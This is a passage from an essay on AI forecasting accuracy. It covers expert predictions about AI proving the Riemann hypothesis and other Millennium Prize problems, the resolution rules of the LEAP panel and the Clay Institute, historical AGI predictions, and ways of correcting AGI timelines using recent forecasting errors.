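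Experts with high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The press later identified it as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it about two months after that period ended. Hassabis was much closer on this question than Clay's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems.

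Even people close to the work had little warning that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the hypothesis "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and he found the full proof in November "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just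 solved math’s most famous problem*.

#### The official answer may be "No"

LEAP's question may still resolve as "No" for 2027. The criteria in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* require credible reports of a solution from the Clay Mathematics Institute. For substantial AI assistance, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. Clay's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) allow it to consider a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Clay hasn't decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge, and its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

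Some forecasters had read these rules closely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also co-wrote the LEAP report, explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040. If the 2027 question resolves as "No", he will score very well on it even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Someone who expected AI to solve the problems and gave 60% for 2027 would score very badly.

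The panel's 10% and 20% are therefore partly forecasts of what Clay will do. If the experts had been asked only about the mathematics, their probabilities might have been higher and their mistake smaller than it seems. But the delay can't explain the 2023 survey's date of 2050, because two more years make little difference to a 27-year wait.

### Predictions from earlier decades

Recent forecasts have mostly been too late, but older ones were often too early. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 fits this pattern. Predictions looked much the same whether they came from experts or non-experts, and those that had already failed resembled the current ones. This suggests that many people chose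 dates near enough to be interesting but too far away to embarrass them, although the pattern can't prove that motive.

Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the term "superforecaster", found in a long study of political predictions that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey of AI researchers, cites this as a reason to doubt AI experts too. But it also suggests that experts could use long-run trends, which have been remarkably regular in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs. The 2022 tournament gives some support to both points, since its participants failed to beat a simple trend.

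Very few studies have scored forecasts over periods as long as those in AGI forecasting. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published one, using predictions experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders, where expertise had not helped even in the short run. This is modest evidence that short-run tests can help identify which long-range forecasts deserve some trust. But the researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change, and a forecaster can do well on those by predicting no change.

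### From short-run accuracy to AGI dates

Readers could use the size of recent errors to correct AGI forecasts. LEAP's experts assumed that the time horizon doubles every seven months, but it has recently doubled every four. If their AGI dates depend on the same assumption, progress towards AGI should be about 1.8 times as fast as they think. The wait until their 50% date would then shrink from about 31 years to 17, moving the date from around 2057 to the mid-2040s (calculated here).

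In the surveys of AI researchers, people's forecasts for particular tasks had little connection with their forecasts for human-level AI, so correcting the task forecasts may not change the others. Some experts also expect AGI late because they think a breakthrough is missing, or because they expect governments to intervene, and faster progress on benchmarks doesn't address either reason.

Whether AGI forecasts should be corrected to earlier or later dates also depends on the period studied. Someone who studied the record in 2010 would have moved them later, since several decades of predictions had failed, while someone who studies only the years since 2021 would move them earlier. The recent record is more relevant because it concerns today's methods, but it covers one episode of unusually fast progress and could mislead if growth in computing power slows.

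Asking more questions adds less information than their number suggests, because progress in language models affects most of the answers. Under the formula for correlated errors in the previous section, a hundred AI questions with an average correlation of 0.2 provide less information than five independent ones (calculated here). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Several years of these tournaments would test calibration better, especially if the questions covered sales, employment and AI failures as well as benchmarks.

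Tournament questions also have clear answers, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that such questions don't represent the messiness of real situations. Skill at forecasting a test score may not extend to an event whose definition people still dispute. The Millennium question shows that even a question with detailed rules can differ greatly from the event people care about.

The tournament's next large set of questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance. If he affirms it, the result will favour someone who gave it a 25% chance over the superforecasters by 25 to 1 (this ratio and the next are calculated here), enough to change how much anyone should trust the superforecasters about AGI. If he doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.3 to 1, and a person who expects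 AGI in the early 2030s will have little reason to give up that view.
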